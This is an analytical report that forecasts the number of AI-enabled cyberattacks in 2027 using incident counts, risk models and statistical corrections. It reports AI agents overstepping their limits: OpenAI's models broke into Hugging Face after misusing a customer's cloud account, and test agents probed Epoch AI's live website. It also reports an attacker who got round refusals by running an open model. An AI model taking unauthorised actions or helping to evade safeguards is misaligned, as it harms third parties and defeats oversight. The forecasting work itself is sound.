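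The best models of late 2026 are probably at or beyond the level in the right-hand column. Claude Mythos Preview had already solved all of AISI's longest hacking tasks in the spring.

The AI available in autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. No single factor explained the increases. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the unusually narrow ranges those experts gave. The narrow ranges are a flaw in the method, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

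Human and simulated experts disagreed most about the quantities needed to forecast frequency, such as the number of gangs and attempts. The simulated experts' figures for these were up to 70 percent lower, while the two groups' estimates of chances differed by 6 percent on average. The humans also expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this gap supports that advice.

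### A model of one rare ability

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers a single scenario in more depth. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself, and the paper focuses on worms that destroy or lock data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

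Their model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage they would do. Ability depends mainly on what the two researchers call an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Something close to an experiment on this took place in April 2017, when a group leaked such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Both worms used them within two months. Willingness is easier to establish than in most scenarios, because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker.

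Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If AI let a quarter of these moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, 2,500 to 25,000 people could become newly capable. Halstead and Righetti count only about 100 to 1,000 criminal groups and a few dozen states at higher capability levels. An improvement in one ability could therefore multiply the number of capable attackers many times, although most of them would never release a worm.

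The two researchers also surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. When respondents assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The annual damage they expected from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both answers predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model without safeguards would be enough if it were as good as Mythos Preview. Such models probably arrived in the autumn of 2026, so the condition in their question may already be met.

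This model is more useful for estimating damage than frequency. A new NotPetya would count as one operation but have perhaps thousands of victims. The SaferAI approach suits the common attacks that make up most of the incident count. However, it can't give a growth factor for a type of attack that never happened before AI, because the starting rate is zero.

### The objection that benchmark success is not risk

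Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that many benchmark papers treat a solved task as direct evidence of risk. They compare this with a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make an AI misidentify it. Researchers have cited an early paper on the subject more than 18,000 times, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using mathematically optimised adversarial examples to do harm. People who wanted to fool a vision system used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

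A benchmark can also test the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly AI writes emails measures something these scammers don't want.

Both risk models partly answer the objection, because they estimate the number of attackers separately from their ability and include reasons why a capable attacker might not attack. But the SaferAI team acknowledges that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to any factor in its model. These links still rest on judgements, though readers can now see and dispute each one.

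Real events give some reason to dispute two of the simulated experts' judgements. They expected the largest increase in invoice fraud, partly because AI can write personalised emails, but fluent AI-written emails brought no visible jump in phishing in 2023. This comparison is loose, since invoice fraud is only one use of phishing and models had improved greatly by 2025. The simulated experts also never made attempts per attacker the main cause of a change in damage, on the grounds that more attacks bring more risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. The cheap, fast tools used in the autumn attacks suggest that the experts underrated this factor.

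### Capability growth and incident growth

Comparing growth rates is the only direct check on the link between capability and attacks. The time horizon of the best models grew about 5.9-fold a year. The number of reports in which AI carried out attack work grew about 7-fold from 2025 to 2026, and the number of reports of all kinds grew about 2.5-fold.

A simple way to relate them is to suppose that the number of incidents N depends on the time horizon H as

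N = k × H^b,

where k is a constant and b measures how strongly incidents respond. If b is 1, doubling the time horizon doubles the number of incidents. If b is 0.5, it raises the number by 41 percent. The formula gives

b = ln(growth in incidents) ÷ ln(growth in capability).

For attack work, b = ln 6.9 ÷ ln 5.9 ≈ 1.1. For all reports, b = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5.9 ≈ 0.5.

The evidence is far too thin to conclude that attacks largely run by AI rise in step with capability. Miessler's list has no such attacks in 2024, so there is only one growth factor to compare with the growth in capability, and almost any formula can fit two annual counts. The count went from 13 to a full-year rate of 90. The next figure would be about 620 if the count grew by the same multiple again, or 167 if it grew by the same amount, and both rules fit the existing data perfectly.

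The two growth rates are also uncertain. Estimated growth in attack work ranged from roughly 4-fold to 12-fold, before any allowance for clustering, and growth in capability was 2.8-fold in the slow case and 15-fold in the fast case. Combining the extremes puts b anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4. With another year of 5.9-fold growth in capability, incidents could grow by a factor of anywhere from 2.5 to 70.

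Many other things grew over the same year, including the number of public hacking scaffolds, the use of AI agents and press interest in AI attacks. Any of them would appear to explain the rise equally well. If better reporting accounts for a factor of two in the rise, true growth was 3.5-fold and b falls to about 0.7.

Most attackers use older models, so the time horizon of the best models isn't quite the right measure either. A constant lag would not affect the growth rate, but open-weight models' lag shortened from 6–10 months to 4–7. At the midpoints of these ranges, attackers gained an extra two and a half months of progress, so the ability available to them grew about 8.5 times. This lowers b from 1.1 to 0.9.

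The value of b may not be constant. Once a model can reliably do everything an attack on a small shop requires, a longer time horizon doesn't raise the chance of success there, but it may make a harder target feasible for the first time. Incidents could level off for one kind of victim while rising sharply for another.

For attack work, a forecaster could reasonably assume that the number of incidents grows with capability raised to a power between 0.5 and 1. A 5.9-fold gain in capability would then bring 2.4 to 5.9 times as many incidents. This range is a judgement that allows for better reporting in 2026 and for the bottlenecks described below. Better evidence would come from monthly incident counts, dated by when each attack began, over several releases of open-weight models. If capability drives the number of incidents, takeovers of whole networks should rise more after a strong release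 than simple logins with stolen passwords.

### What the autumn rise suggests

The NCSC described the autumn's AI-assisted attacks as faster and cheaper but not novel. This suggests more attackers and more attempts, rather than attacks that depend on skills only the newest models have.

Cheaper attempts can increase attacks even if each one is less likely to work. An attacker who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability p pays c ÷ p per success on average. If an attempt by hand costs $500 in labour and works 5 percent of the time, each success costs $10,000. If an AI agent makes an attempt for $5 and succeeds only 1 percent of the time, each success costs $500. The agent would therefore make it profitable to attack a company from which a thief could make $1,000.

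*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) predicted this pattern in May. Koch argued from other people's evidence that AI mainly reduces the time, skill and money that existing kinds of attack require, and that most criminals would use ready-made services without becoming expert hackers. He expected criminal services to package AI agents in 18 to 36 months, which now looks slow, since attackers can already combine a free scaffold with a cheap model. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC had also judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more state and non-state attackers the means to break in.

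But the effects of low price and capability are hard to separate, because a cheap model that almost never succeeds is an expensive way to break in. A model's price matters only once the model is capable enough. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, shortly before the rise that the NCSC dates to September. The timing fits the explanation that access drove the rise, but it doesn't show that attackers used GLM-5.3.

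The capability of cheap open-weight models is therefore the one to track when forecasting most attacks in 2027. The newest closed models matter most for forecasting accidents at the companies that build them and attacks by people who steal access to them.

### Bottlenecks and defences

Many attackers don't need more skill. A stolen password, for example, works equally well for a person and for the best AI model. AI can help these attackers make more attempts, but it can do little to raise the chance that each one succeeds.

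AI may still bring in attackers who lacked the skill before. Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts and found that a user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score. They also saw more low- and medium-skilled users asking for help with live operations. This evidence is only suggestive, because Claude graded the skill and Anthropic designed the score. If the findings are right, the number of attackers could grow faster than the number of skilled hackers.

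Criminals also have to turn access into money. Some of the human experts in the SaferAI study argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is gaining its trust, and one well-known group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Only about 30 percent of victims pay. The ransom depends on what a company can afford, and too large a demand may put it out of business. In the example without AI, a gang of ten people breaks into about 13 companies a year and gets paid by about four. Twice as many break-ins would mean twice as many negotiations, which AI might or might not be able to handle.

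This limit is weaker for spies, who want information, and for thieves who want to use AI models at someone else's expense, as Perplexity's attacker did. It doesn't apply to accidents. A forecast for AI developers should therefore give it less weight than a forecast for all organisations.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

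Suppose AI makes attackers 50 percent more likely to succeed against the same defences, while defenders close 40 percent of the openings. The chance of success is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what it was, a slight fall. The SaferAI model does not include defenders' response to AI because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster, which is plausible for the next year. Small companies are often slow to install fixes, and several people in the worm survey doubted that even a four-month head start with a new model would be enough for defenders.

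Defence is likely to redirect attackers as well as stop them. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and help from insiders. Benchmarks of software exploitation would reveal little about such a shift.

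Better defence reduces victims more reliably than it reduces recorded operations. The agent that Perplexity blocked still counts as an incident, and cheap agents let an attacker who fails at one company move on to the next. A forecast of operations should therefore be reduced less for better defence than a forecast of successful break-ins.

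## Calculate the forecast

Forecasters can extrapolate trends for all organisations because they have hundreds of past incidents to work from. For AI developers they have only four, so they need formulas made for very small counts.

### All reported incidents

The forecast is for the number of entries dated 2027 in *AI Hacking Incidents* on 31 January 2028. The count needs a closing date because Miessler keeps adding old cases. It includes the deepfake frauds that the minimum definition leaves out, because removing them would mean reading every entry.

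The two simplest forecasts assume that 2027 brings the same number of reports as 2026, or the same growth.

| Reports in 2027 | Same number as 2026 | Same growth as 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 201 | 201 × 2.5 ≈ 500 |
| AI did attack work | 90 | 90 × 6.9 ≈ 620 |
| AI only assisted | 111 | 111 × 1.7 ≈ 185 |

The right-hand column is impossible, because there can't be 620 attacks of one kind among 500 attacks of all kinds. At least one of the trends can't continue through 2027.

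The repair is to forecast the total and the share separately, then multiply them. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the part can never outgrow the whole. AI did attack work in 0 percent of the entries for 2024, 16 percent for 2025 and 45 percent for 2026. Adding another 29 points would give 74 percent in 2027, but 103 percent the year after. Odds avoid this problem. The odds are the share divided by the remainder, and they rose from 13/67 ≈ 0.19 to 79/98 ≈ 0.81, a factor of about 4.2. If they rise by the same factor again, they reach about 3.35, and the share is

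3.35 ÷ (1 + 3.35) ≈ 77 percent.

If the shift is half as strong, the odds are multiplied by √4.2 ≈ 2, and the share rises from 45 to 62 percent. Two non-zero shares are too few to show whether the full or the half shift is more likely. A second series suggests that the share won't stay at 45 percent. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, which multiplied the odds by 2.6.

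The total has grown by a smaller factor each year: 5.4, then 3.0, then 2.5. If the factor falls again, to about 2, there would be 400 reports in 2027. CrowdStrike reported slower growth of 89 percent, a figure that OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) also reports. Growth at that rate would give 380.

| Scenario for 2027 | All reports | Share with attack work | Attack work | Assisted |
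|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 201 | 45% | 90 | 111 |
| Growth slows and the share shifts half as far | 400 | 62% | 250 | 150 |
| The total's growth and the share's shift both repeat | 500 | 77% | 385 | 115 |
| Attack work and assisted cases each repeat their own growth | 805 | 77% | 620 | 185 |

The second row is the most plausible. The last row is consistent, but total reports would have to grow fourfold after three years of slowing growth, and attack work would have to grow slightly faster than capability. It seems reasonable to assume that incidents grow with capability raised to a power between 0.5 and 1. A 5.9-fold gain in capability then gives 219 to 531 reports of attack work, which covers the second and third rows.

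### Correct for late reports

The 2026 count is still incomplete. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, use a simple correction:

corrected count = reported count ÷ share of incidents that normally surface by that age.

In their data, the raw counts showed cyber incidents falling in recent months, and the corrected counts showed them rising.

The correction can be very large. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) reports that of the US data breaches that occurred in January 2022, only 5 were public by the end of that month and 23 by the end of February, but 91 were public by December. Someone who knew this pattern in advance could have divided the 23 known by the end of February by 0.25 and got about the right answer. Dividing the 5 known by the end of January by 0.055 also gives 91, but this is much less reliable,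 because the 5 could easily have been 2 or 11 by chance, which would have given 36 or 200. It is better to leave the newest month or two out of a trend than to correct them.

Reporting delays also change over time. When Sangari and Dallal checked their corrections against counts from a year later, one set was too low for the most recent months and another was mostly too high. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that delays were getting longer in breach reports to eight US states. If delays are getting longer, a correction based on old delays is too small.

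Nobody has published the pattern of delays for AI-enabled intrusions, although it could be measured from a year of monthly copies of Miessler's list. Two assumptions show how much correcting the forecast could matter. If attacks come twice as fast in the last 44 days of 2026 as they did earlier in the year, the year's total is about 226 instead of 201. If a tenth of the year's entries have also yet to surface, the total rises to about 251. That is 3.1 times the 2025 total, and the same growth again would give about 785 reports in 2027 instead of 500. The correction has such a large effect because it raises both the starting level and the growth factor.

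On 31 January 2028, the 2027 count will also be missing cases that surface later. The forecast should therefore start from the 2026 count as it stands on 31 January 2027, without a correction for cases that surface after that date. If that count is about 226, a 2027 count 1.8 times as large would reach 400.

### Allow for clusters

If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts usually vary more than this, which is called overdispersion. The monthly entries for 2024 on Miessler's list are an example:

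1, 5, 0, 2, 3, 1, 4, 1, 1, 6, 0, 3.

The monthly counts have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 3.8, or 1.7 times the mean. All five February entries and three of the six October entries describe named groups that used ChatGPT. Each month's batch probably came from a single report. Counting each batch once reduces the ratio to about 1.2, so most of the excess variation came from how the cases were published rather than how attackers behaved.

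Ordinary data breaches cluster too. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examines ten years of publicly reported US breaches. The Poisson distribution fitted the daily counts very badly, while the negative binomial, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean, fitted well. The paper suggests the clustering arises because different organisations and attackers have different rates, or because companies announce breaches on days when fewer people will notice.

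Edwards and colleagues found no upward trend in those ten years, despite alarming industry reports. In their simulations, a 62 percent rise from one year to the next happened by chance 14 percent of the time. That figure looks far too high, because their model has about 73 malicious breaches a year and should produce such a rise less than 1 percent of the time if days are independent. They are still right to warn about single-year jumps, but chance can't explain the rise from 80 to a rate of 201. Even if the variance were five times the mean, the 95 percent range for the growth factor would be 1.4 to 4.5. A flat decade also doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay flat, since Avanzi and colleagues found that breaches were fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

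Clusters have two kinds of cause, which *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) treats with different models. Many attackers may respond to the same event, such as the release of a new tool or the publication of a flaw. Or one attack may lead to others, for example because it yields passwords that work elsewhere. A Hawkes process describes the second kind. Its rate at time t is

rate(t) = λ₀ + the sum, over all past attacks, of m × e^(−δ × time since that attack),

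where λ₀ is the background rate. Each attack raises the rate by m, the effect fades at speed δ, and each attack triggers m/δ further attacks on average.

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted this model to 2,528 attacks from Hackmageddon's list for 2021. It estimated m/δ at 0.61, so each spontaneous attack grows into a cluster of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.6 attacks on average. Adding the dates on which new software flaws became public lowered the estimate to 0.36. Many attacks that seemed to be triggered by earlier attacks were therefore responses to the same new flaws. The fitted effect of an attack also halves in about 11 hours, so some of the clustering may only reflect entries that share a date.

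A burst of attacks after a new tool or flaw should therefore raise the forecast for the next few weeks much more than the forecast for the year. Clustering also widens the forecast's range. With a mean of 400, a Poisson distribution gives a 95 percent range of about 360 to 440. With m/δ at 0.61, the variance over a long period is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61)² ≈ 6.6 times the mean, and the range is about 300 to 500. The growth scenarios differ by more than that, so most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

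### Add a capability scenario

An open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would give attackers an agent that can take over a hardened network, and no developer could switch it off. Some attackers already turn to open models when closed ones refuse. In July, the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) described an attacker who ran DeepSeek through an agent scaffold after Western platforms refused offensive tasks.

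The model's effect on the 2027 count depends on when it arrives and how much it raises the rate. Suppose that without it, reports of attack work run at 15 a month, twice the 2026 average. That is plausible because the 2026 average includes the quieter months before the autumn rise. Suppose also that the model doubles the rate, starting two months after people can download it. The doubling and the two-month delay are both judgements. The estimated chance that the model would arrive was 50 percent by the end of April and 85 percent by the end of the year, so about 60 percent by the end of June is reasonable.

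| When the model arrives | Probability | Months at 15 / at 30 | Reports of attack work |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of June (calculated for end of April) | 60% | 6 / 6 | 270 |
| July to December (calculated for end of September) | 25% | 11 / 1 | 195 |
| Not in 2027 | 15% | 12 / 0 | 180 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives

0.60 × 270 + 0.25 × 195 + 0.15 × 180 ≈ 238.

This is close to the 250 calculated from the total and the share, although the two calculations use some of the same assumptions about growth. Even if a model that doubles the rate arrives in April, it raises the year's count by only half, because it affects six months. If it triples the rate, the average is about 295.

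Scenarios also make it easy to update the forecast. If no such model has arrived by the end of June, the first row drops out, the other two probabilities become 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the average falls to about 190.

The forecast for 2027 is about 400 reports of all kinds, with an 80 percent range of 200 to 750. AI does attack work in about 240 of them, with a range of 100 to 500. The ranges are judgements based on the scenarios. The count could fall to the low end if attackers move to models that nobody logs, or if journalists lose interest. The high end is close to the scenario in which attack work and assisted cases each repeat their own past growth. The 400 and 240 are medians. The averages are higher, roughly 450 and 290, because the counts can exceed the medians by more than they can fall short.

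### Hostile intrusions at AI developers

The failed attack on Perplexity is the only publicly known hostile AI-enabled operation against an AI developer in 2026. One event is too few to fit a meaningful trend, but one event in eleven months gives some information about the rate.

Suppose hostile operations arrive independently at a steady rate of λ a month. The Poisson formula for the chance of exactly n in the next s months is

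e^(−λs) × (λs)ⁿ ÷ n!

so the chance of none is e^(−λs). The obvious estimate of λ, after k events in T months, is k/T. But this gives a rate of zero whenever nothing has happened yet, which is too confident. A better estimate is

λ ≈ (k + 0.5) ÷ T.

The extra half comes from a standard starting assumption about unknown rates (the Jeffreys prior), which the forecaster then updates with the observed count. The true rate could still be well above or below the estimate. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the chance of at least one event in the next s months:

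1 − (T ÷ (T + s))^(k + 0.5).

With k = 1, T = 11 and s = 6, the formula gives 1 − (11/17)^1.5 ≈ 48 percent. The table shows the results for each type of operation against AI developers since 1 January 2026.

| Type | k | Rate per year | At least one in 6 months | At least one in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and successful | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 31% |
| Hostile, successful or not | 1 | 1.6 | 48% | 67% |
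| Accident | 1 | 1.6 | 48% | 67% |
| Security test | 2 | 2.7 | 66% | 84% |

The result depends on the starting assumption. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) adds a whole imaginary event instead of half, which raises the six-month chance for k = 1 from 48 to 58 percent. Adding no imaginary event lowers it to 35 percent. With so few cases, a forecaster should not present 48 percent as accurate to the percentage point.

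The calculation is simplest when events are independent, and rare events may be nearly so. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches of at least 500,000 records fitted a Poisson distribution, although all breaches together did not. They point out that with so few large breaches, it is hard to tell a Poisson distribution from the one that fitted all breaches.

### When to start the clock

Starting the clock at the first incident makes the rate look much higher. Counting from 2 November, when Perplexity noticed its attacker, gives k = 1 and T = 1, which raises the chance of another operation within six months from 48 to 95 percent. Making the same mistake with the Hugging Face accident, in which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July, raises the chance from 48 to 70 percent.

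A period that starts with an incident is certain to contain one, so that incident is no evidence of how often they happen. If the first event is the only possible starting point, Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving it out of the count. For Hugging Face, this reduces the forecast from 70 percent to 33 percent. It is better to choose a start date for a reason unrelated to the incidents. We can use 1 January 2026 because the search for cases covered the whole year. Starting in January 2025, the first year with reports of AI doing attack work, would reduce the six-month chance for hostile operations to 29 percent. Starting in 2023 would reduce it further, but AI could not yet have carried out such an attack, so the lack of incidents then is little evidence about 2027.

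### How one case changes the answer

On 20 July, when the Hugging Face intrusion still looked hostile, a forecaster would have put the chance of another hostile operation within six months at 62 percent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI took responsibility the next day. That reduced the number of hostile operations in the count to zero and lowered the forecast to 28 percent.

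Several borderline cases could change the current counts in the same way:

- A gang called TeamPCP breached two popular developer tools in March and told Forbes that AI had sped up its attacks, according to Forbes' *These Hackers Launched A ‘Nightmare’ Attack On AI Developers* (2026). The tools are suppliers, and the evidence of AI use is the gang's own claim, so the case stays out. Including it would raise the twelve-month chance from 67 to 84 percent.
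- In November, an AI agent uploaded password-stealing files to Hugging Face disguised as models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent's only known victim was itself. It targeted the platform's users and not Hugging Face's internal systems, so it belongs in the count for all organisations.
- The AI Incident Database records that agents in a safety test probed the live website of Epoch AI and tried to reach private parts of it. Epoch AI is a research group and not an AI developer, so this accident also belongs only in the wider count.
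- OpenAI's agents used a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal to launch attacks before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This was part of the same operation, so it adds a victim but not an event.

Late reports affect this forecast too. Perplexity took a month to publish its case, and other developers may still be investigating attacks from the autumn. With such small counts, the easiest correction is to shorten T. If only half of the attacks from the last four months are public, those four months count as two, so T is 9 months instead of 11 and the six-month chance rises from 48 to 54 percent.

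### Average over scenarios

The 67 percent chance for 2027 assumes that the rate stays constant, although attacks in general are becoming more common. If the rate is r times as high as in 2026, the chance for the year is 1 − (11 ÷ (11 + 12r))^1.5. A forecaster can calculate this for several values of r and weight the results. The weights here are judgements that allow for two- to threefold growth in attack work and for the possibility that AI developers strengthen their defences after the events of 2026.

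| Rate compared with 2026 | Weight | At least one hostile operation | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 30% | 67% | 31% |
| Twice as high | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| Three times as high | 30% | 89% | 52% |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 42% |

The forecast should average the probabilities, not the rates. The difference is small here, but it grows when the scenarios are far apart. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3 a year. The chance of at least one event is 10 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so the average is 52 percent. Using the average rate of 1.55 would give 79 percent, which is too high because the chance of an event rises more slowly as the rate increases and can't exceed 100 percent.

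The 42 percent estimate for a successful intrusion needs checking because it is based on a count of zero. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that rules of this kind usually overestimate the chance of unprecedented events and recommends using comparable past cases. The two dated ordinary breaches at AI developers from 2023 to 2025 give a rate of 2.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.8 a year. If AI does part of the work in half of such breaches in 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.42) ≈ 34 percent. A reasonable estimate is a little under 40 percent.

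The forecast is therefore an 80 percent chance of at least one hostile AI-enabled operation against AI developers in 2027. The expected number is about 3.3, with an 80 percent range of 0 to 8. That averages one operation for every 15 of the roughly 50 companies in the class, but a famous developer with valuable models should expect more than the average.

Because accidents cluster, the chance of at least one should be somewhat lower than 67 percent at the 2026 rate, and the chance of several in the same month should be higher than the Poisson formula gives. For security tests, 84 percent is probably too low, because other start-ups have an obvious reason to try tests like Cathedral's. Investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion only months after its founding, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

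### Common errors and their signs

Most errors in these calculations leave a sign that someone can spot without knowing the right answer.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating a part and the whole separately | The part grows larger than the whole |
| Comparing an unfinished year with a full one | Estimated growth rises every month although the pace of attacks hasn't changed |
| Ignoring late reports | The latest months always look quiet, then fill up in later copies of the list |
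| Treating a cluster as separate evidence | Many entries share a date, a tool or an original source |
| Using a Poisson range for clustered counts | More than one month in 20 falls outside the 95 percent range |
| Starting the clock at the first incident | Moving the start back a few months sharply reduces the answer |
| Splitting rare events into too many types | The total rises with each new type, because each adds half an imaginary event |
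| Adding capability growth to a trend that already includes it | The same method, applied to 2025, predicts far more reports than 2026 produced |

The easiest error to make is counting AI progress twice. Better models helped cause the growth from 2025 to 2026, so projecting the same growth forward already assumes another year of similar progress. A forecaster should multiply by a capability factor only when starting from a flat rate, or when expecting capability to grow faster or more slowly than before.

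## Compare the forecast with others and score it

The forecasts calculated here for 2027 are about 400 reported attacks and an 80 percent chance of a hostile operation against AI developers. Other people's forecasts are a useful check on these. The published forecasts below cover related topics, such as the disruption of power or water supplies, losses from cybercrime and scores on hacking tests, but none predicts either of the two quantities. The outcomes of most are now known.

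### Why a 4 percent forecast is compatible with hundreds of attacks

In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters gave a final forecast of 4 percent, and the question resolved No. The forecast seems low given a survey cited in the question's background, in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year.

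The probability was low because a single attack had to meet every condition. The table starts from 100 reported AI-enabled operations in six months. The shares are invented, but the cases listed for each condition are real and would fail it.

| Condition | A case that fails it | Share that passes | Operations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI played a substantial part | An ordinary break-in | All | 100 |
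| An official body or major security firm attributes it to a state actor | The attempted theft at Perplexity | 15% | 15 |
| It affects critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries | The Swiss attacks | 20% | 3 |
| It disrupts operations | The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 | 5% | 0.15 |

With 0.15 qualifying attacks expected, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent. The AI condition rules out the fewest attacks, because AI-written phishing emails were enough to meet it and a credible report calling the attack "AI-enabled" was sufficient evidence. The disruption condition rules out the most, even though a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss would have met it.

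The 4 percent is also from the question's last day, when the event had almost no time left to happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of about 20 percent on 12 January and 15 percent in mid-February. If the risk per day had stayed constant, 20 percent with 170 days left would have become 16 percent with 135 days left. Most of that early fall therefore reflects the shorter time left rather than forecasters changing their minds. The January figure is fairer to compare with a forecast for a whole year.

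Extra conditions had the same effect on another prediction. State of AI's *AI cyber attack diplomacy* predicted that an AI-driven attack or deepfake would trigger an emergency debate at the UN or NATO. Anthropic's disclosure of the Chinese campaign led to letters from Congress and agency briefings, but no such debate.

### Forecasts of theft, disaster and escape

Some of the other questions come from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked about a disaster that people would widely attribute to an AI cyberattack. The same two users asked about stolen trade secrets in *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*. Neither event happened before the deadline at the end of 2024. (The outcome of the theft question comes from a copy on a betting site,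 Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*.)

Three more questions were about AI breaking into systems on its own. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had a deadline three weeks away. A version with a 2033 deadline stood at 88 percent in April 2025, according to Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, and at 99 percent in June 2026, according to a list beside Metaculus' *First curated AI-written LessWrong post*. The answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is a date.

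| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-attributed, AI-enabled disruption of G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 20% in January 2026, 4% at the close | 67 | No |
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion before 2025 | 0.5% at the close | 84 | No |
| Theft of intellectual property over $10 million before 2025 | 5% in October 2024 | 63 | No |
| AI gains unauthorised access independently before 2025 | 5% in December 2024 | 29 | No |
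| The same before 2033 | 99% in June 2026 | Not listed | Apparently met in 2026 |
| First unauthorised access by an AI outside its own environment | July 2028, as of July 2025 | 14 | 2026 |
| First significant harm by an AI agent like Auto-GPT | May 2024, as of mid-2023 | 43 | Still unresolved in mid-2025 |
| Confirmation before 2027 that the Hugging Face attackers took OpenAI model weights | 7% in September 2026 | 14 | Open until the end of 2026 |

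Forecasters were nearly certain that an AI would eventually break into something on its own, but they expected it too late. The Hugging Face attack came two years before the median date of July 2028. In November 2025, two months before one of Anthropic's models broke into an outside organisation, the Metaculus median had moved later, to November 2028. The miss wasn't terrible, because forecasters had given about a one-in-four chance of a date before the end of January 2027.

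Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) probably erred in the other direction. Its forecasters expected an early kind of AI agent to do significant harm within a year, but the question was still unresolved two years later.

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* (2026) gives a 7 percent chance that somebody will confirm a theft of OpenAI's model weights (its parameters) by the deadline. The chance of a theft could be higher, because the question would also resolve No if nobody discovered the theft.

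### Why cybercrime losses are a poor substitute

The largest expert survey on the subject asked about money. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public answered questions between 19 May and 10 June. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected these losses to be reported to the FBI:

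| AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Growth per year, 2026–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 13% |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 18% |

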